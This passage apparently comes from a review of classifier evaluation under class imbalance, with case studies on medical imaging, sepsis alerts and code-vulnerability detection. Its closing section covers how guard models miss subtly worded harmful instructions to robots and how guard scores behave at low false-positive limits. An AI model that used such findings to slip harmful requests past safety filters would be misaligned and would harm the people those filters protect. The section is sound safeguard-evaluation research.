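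Enlarged heart is a clear case of decision collapse. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy blame short training and low image resolution for the lack of detections at a threshold of 0.5, but the ideal-scorer formulas suggest that a model with correct probabilities and the same ROC-AUC would still find only about 8 of the 324 enlarged hearts. For seven of the 11 findings with no detections, the formulas predict less than one detection each. The largest mismatch between the formulas and the results is for atelectasis, where the formulas predict about 29 detections among some 1,300 positives. Better training would help mainly by improving the ranking, and even a ROC-AUC of 0.90 for enlarged heart would give a recall of only about 14% at this threshold.

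A lower threshold would improve detection of some findings much more than others. By the same formulas, setting it to the prevalence would find about 240 of the 324 enlarged hearts, with 2,900 false alarms. For fibrosis, it would produce about 39 false alarms for every case found. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy say the network has learned a usable ordering for all 14 findings. That seems too generous for fibrosis, where the ranking is better than chance but not by enough to be of much use.

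The network's Brier score averaged 0.045. A predictor that ignores the image and always answers with the prevalence π has a Brier score of π(1 − π), which averages 0.047 over the 14 findings, so the network is only 4% better. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy call this difference a calibration advantage, but the constant predictor is already calibrated, so any gain over it has to come from telling images apart. The possible gain is also small when positives are rare. For enlarged heart, even correct probabilities with a ROC-AUC of 0.83 would improve on the constant predictor's score by only about 9%.

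The results come from a single training run of four epochs. The images were 64 pixels wide and were enlarged to the network's 224, so small findings were largely lost before training began. An earlier network trained on the full training set had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.77. The test set has only 24 hernias, and the 95% interval for the hernia ROC-AUC runs from 0.615 to 0.820.

### Early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus

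Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer, so patients have regular camera examinations. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect early neoplasia (cancer or its precursors) in images from these examinations. Eleven teams trained networks on 158 images with neoplasia and 2,937 without, a ratio of 1:19.

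In the test set, 3,232 of the 26,408 images show neoplasia, about one positive for every seven negatives, although the organisers say the set reflects the low prevalence of routine practice. To evaluate at a lower prevalence, they also drew 1,000 random samples, each with all the negatives and only enough positives for a ratio of 1:100. The main metric was precision at 90% recall.

| | Full test set (1:7) | Samples at 1:100 |
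|---|---|---|
| Winner's precision at 90% recall | 0.320 | 0.035 |
| Highest PR-AUC | 0.822 (German Cancer Research Center) | 0.532 (University of Tokyo) |

The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, had a ROC-AUC of 0.920. Its precision of 0.320 implies a false positive rate of about 27%. At a class ratio of 1:100, the same rates would give a precision of 0.033, so the ratio alone explains the drop. No team reached a precision of 4% at that ratio. In a sample with 232 positives, the winner would find 209 and produce about 5,800 false positives.

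Lowering the prevalence also changed which team led on PR-AUC. The German team had the highest PR-AUC on the full test set, but at 1:100 the Tokyo team led in 58% of the samples and a South Korean team in 40%. The German team still ranked first in about 60% of the samples on ROC-AUC and on precision at 90% recall. One would expect this reversal if the other two teams were more accurate among the cases they scored highest, which count for more in PR-AUC as positives get rarer.

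Tokyo's PR-AUC of 0.532 is a lift of 54, about twice what a ROC-AUC of 0.92 would give if the scores of positives and negatives followed normal curves of equal width. Yet its precision at 90% recall was only about 3%. In the example images, all the teams detected the more advanced cases, but most missed the faintest ones. This suggests that the obvious cancers probably fill the top of the ranking, which raises PR-AUC, while the subtle ones rank below many negatives, which lowers precision at high recall.

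Requiring 90% recall causes too many false alarms here. In the University of York team's validation data, precision was 78% at 66% recall. Reaching 90% recall meant lowering the threshold to 0.0078, which reduced precision to 9%.

The competition did not test how well a threshold chosen in advance would work, because the organisers set each team's threshold on the test images. All three metrics therefore depend only on the ranking. The Tokyo network's results varied between data sets, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images but 0.771 on the organisers' separate validation set. The reported intervals may also be too narrow, because the organisers resampled images rather than patients, and images of one patient tend to resemble each other.

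### A hospital alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version is a logistic regression, and the second, from 2022, is an ensemble of decision trees. Neither is a neural network, but the metrics work the same way.

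*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis, and found a ROC-AUC of 0.63. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) cites earlier research that found 33% recall and 12% precision at the standard alert thresholds. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 18%.

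The model raised an alarm for nearly a fifth of all patients, so its decisions had not collapsed to the majority class. It ranked patients poorly, and if the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow normal curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 0.63 gives the same recall of 33% at that false positive rate. On those curves, lowering the threshold to raise recall to 60% would flag about 41% of the patients without sepsis.

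Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pools later evaluations with more than 900,000 patients or stays and finds 0.65. Part of the gap comes from how positives were defined. One of the 2021 researchers explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which his team considered too imprecise.

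The second version ranks patients much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set each system's threshold so that recall was 60%:

| Health system | Prevalence | ROC-AUC | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
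| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the highest ROC-AUC and a third of Oregon's false positive rate, but its precision is lower because sepsis is rarer there. The threshold that gave 60% recall also varied between hospitals, from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital can't assume that another's threshold will give it the same recall.

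These figures count one outcome per visit, but a doctor sees individual alarms, so Wong and colleagues also checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each score. By this measure, ROC-AUC was 0.75 to 0.86 and precision was 2% to 4%. The reported rates imply a class ratio of roughly 1:400 for single scores, compared with 1:15 to 1:55 for visits by the same patients. Positives are rarer among single scores because most scores of a patient who develops sepsis come more than four hours before it starts, and those count as negatives.

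Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a larger difference in three Boston-area hospitals, where 3.3% of 31,951 stays involved sepsis. ROC-AUC was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. Precision fell from 14.5% per stay to about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alarms for every correct one. They calculated ROC-AUC for each hour after admission and averaged the results. This probably explains part of the difference from Wong and colleagues' results, because scores and sepsis are both more common early in a stay, and comparing patients at the same hour removes that advantage. They also used Epic's general version, while the other four systems had tuned theirs to local data.

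A shared threshold can miss a much larger share of cases in one age group than in another. Among patients under 34, the class ratio was 1:141 and ROC-AUC was 0.87, but recall was only 35% at the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for initial evaluation. Among patients over 69, the ratio was 1:13 and recall at the same threshold was 67%, although ROC-AUC was only 0.75. The younger group shows a mild form of decision collapse. By the ideal-scorer formulas, lowering the threshold until it flagged 10% of the younger patients without sepsis would raise recall to about 62%, but precision would fall from 23% to about 4%.

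The second version's main problem is too many false alarms. Its reported recall is also higher than its recall in practice, because Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. These patients were 30% of all cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower recall there from 60% to 42%. Neither study shows whether the alarms save lives.

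### Security flaws in software

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a collection of 6,968 program functions with a security flaw and 228,800 without, a ratio of about 1:33. It was intended as a more realistic test than earlier collections such as BigVul. In a manual check, only 25% of the functions BigVul labels as flawed really were. In addition, 12.7% of the flawed functions in BigVul's test set also appeared in its training set.

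The results for StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, show what a difference this makes:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 | Flaws missed at a 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 0.683 | 69% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 0.031 | 97% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 0.181 | 90% |

Accuracy rose while F1 fell sharply. On the PrimeVul test set, labeling every function safe gives 97.3% accuracy, higher than either StarCoder2 result. Because the number of test functions is known, accuracy and F1 together determine the confusion matrix. By this calculation, the model found 12 of the 695 flaws and raised 71 false alarms when trained on BigVul, and found 85 and raised 162 when trained on PrimeVul.

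The first of these results looks like decision collapse, but the problem is mostly weak ranking, which moving the threshold would not fix. If false alarms are allowed on 0.5% of the safe functions, or about 126 of them, the model still finds only 3% of the flaws. After retraining, it finds 10% at the same limit, which is 20 times what a random ranking would find but far too little for a security team.

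The results of weighting the flawed functions 5 to 40 times as heavily support this diagnosis. In UniXcoder, a smaller model, weighting raised F1 somewhat, but the model still missed around 90% of flaws at the 0.5% limit. Ding and colleagues conclude that this rules out class imbalance as the cause. Their conclusion is too strong, because class weights mainly shift the scores and can't replace missing examples of flaws.

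They also tested 564 flawed functions, each paired with its repaired version. The retrained StarCoder2 called both versions safe in 88% of pairs. It labelled both correctly in 13 pairs and got both wrong in 7. These labels depend on a single threshold, so the model might still have scored the flawed version slightly higher in many of the other pairs. Comparing the two scores in every pair would show whether it can tell a flawed function from its repair.

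The language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) later reported similar scores. Its best F1 was 0.207, from a fine-tuned UniXcoder, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. A classifier that used only simple measurements of the code reached 0.203, which suggests the language model had learned little beyond such surface properties.

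*Beyond the Data* (Lekeufack Foulefack, Djifack and Marchetto, 2026) reports an MCC of 0.000 and a recall of 0.500 for IVDetect, a network that analyses code as a graph, on two collections with about 12% flawed functions. The reported precision, recall and F1 match those of a classifier that calls every function safe, when each metric is averaged over the two classes. The network had therefore collapsed completely, though the paper describes its behaviour only as nearly random. Its recall on flaws was zero, like that of the three tree-based models in Tanna and colleagues' credit study that predicted no defaults.

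Balancing the training data raised IVDetect's MCC to between 0.35 and 0.45 on these two collections, so the code evidently contained enough information to partly separate the classes. But without a ROC-AUC for the original network, we cannot tell whether lowering its threshold would have been enough.

Focal loss left the MCC at zero on both collections, possibly because of its settings. Lekeufack Foulefack and colleagues set α, the class weight, to 0.25, which in their formula gives flawed functions a third of the weight of safe ones, although they say it favours the flawed ones. On a larger collection, where 29.5% of the functions were flawed, the same loss raised the MCC from 0 to 0.67.

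### Filters for harmful requests

Companies use classifiers called guard models to catch harmful requests to AI systems. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested several on written instructions for robots, with the harm worded at three levels from subtle to obvious. Its researchers set each guard's threshold so that it flagged one of 71 harmless instructions, a false positive rate of 1.4%. The results for one widely used guard, Llama Guard 3, were:

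| How obvious the harm is | ROC-AUC | Harmful instructions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 0.84 | 75% |
| Clearer | 0.98 | 19% |
| Obvious | 1.00 | 3% |

At the middle level, the guards' problem was at least partly decision collapse. Their scores already separated harmful from harmless instructions well, and resetting the original thresholds closed most of the gap.

For the subtle instructions, by contrast, a respectable ROC-AUC of 0.84 is consistent with missing most of the harmful ones. If the scores for harmful and harmless instructions followed normal distributions with equal spread, about 79% of the harmful ones would get through at this false positive rate, close to the 75% observed. Across all the guards, ROC-AUC for subtle harm was between 0.74 and 0.96, and 50% to 90% of the harmful instructions got through at false positive rates of 1.4% to 2.8%. Allowing a false positive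 rate of up to 9.9% reduced this to between 13% and 62%. A better ranking would help more than a lower threshold, and it seems achievable, because a simple classifier based only on word counts had a ROC-AUC of 0.97, although it had the advantage of training on the study's own instructions.

The test included only 71 harmless instructions, with one false alarm, so the true false positive rate could be well below 1% or as high as about 7%. Harmful instructions were also more common in the test than they would be in normal use. At the measured rates, about half of Llama Guard 3's alarms would be correct if a robot received one subtly harmful instruction for every 17 harmless ones, and about one in eight would be correct if it received one for every 127.

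PR-AUC from such tests is even harder to apply to normal use. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports a PR-AUC of 0.803 and a ROC-AUC of 0.824 for an older version of Llama Guard on text prompts and responses. Values this close are typical of nearly balanced data. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter guard had a PR-AUC of 0.846 and found 68% of harmful content at a false positive rate of about 10%. With one harmful item for every 127 safe ones, those rates would give a precision of 5%.

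F1 can hide large differences between content guards at low false positive rates. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their classifier, Iris, with general language models prompted to judge conversations. On user requests, Iris had an F1 of 0.888 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 0.885. But when each could flag at most 5% of the safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek only 46.6%.

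This is probably because models that reason before answering give scores very close to 0 or 1. Suppose such a model gives a score of almost exactly 1 to 85% of the harmful requests and 8% of the safe ones. Its yes-or-no answers are good, but a threshold that flags fewer safe requests also misses many harmful ones, because it has to separate nearly identical scores. Iris was trained to produce graded scores, so raising its threshold reduces recall less.

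Even a 5% limit on the false-positive rate is loose when harmful requests are rare. With one harmful request for every 17 harmless ones, Iris's rates would give a precision of 48%. With one for every 127, precision would fall to 11%, and a million requests would produce nearly 50,000 false alarms for human reviewers to check.
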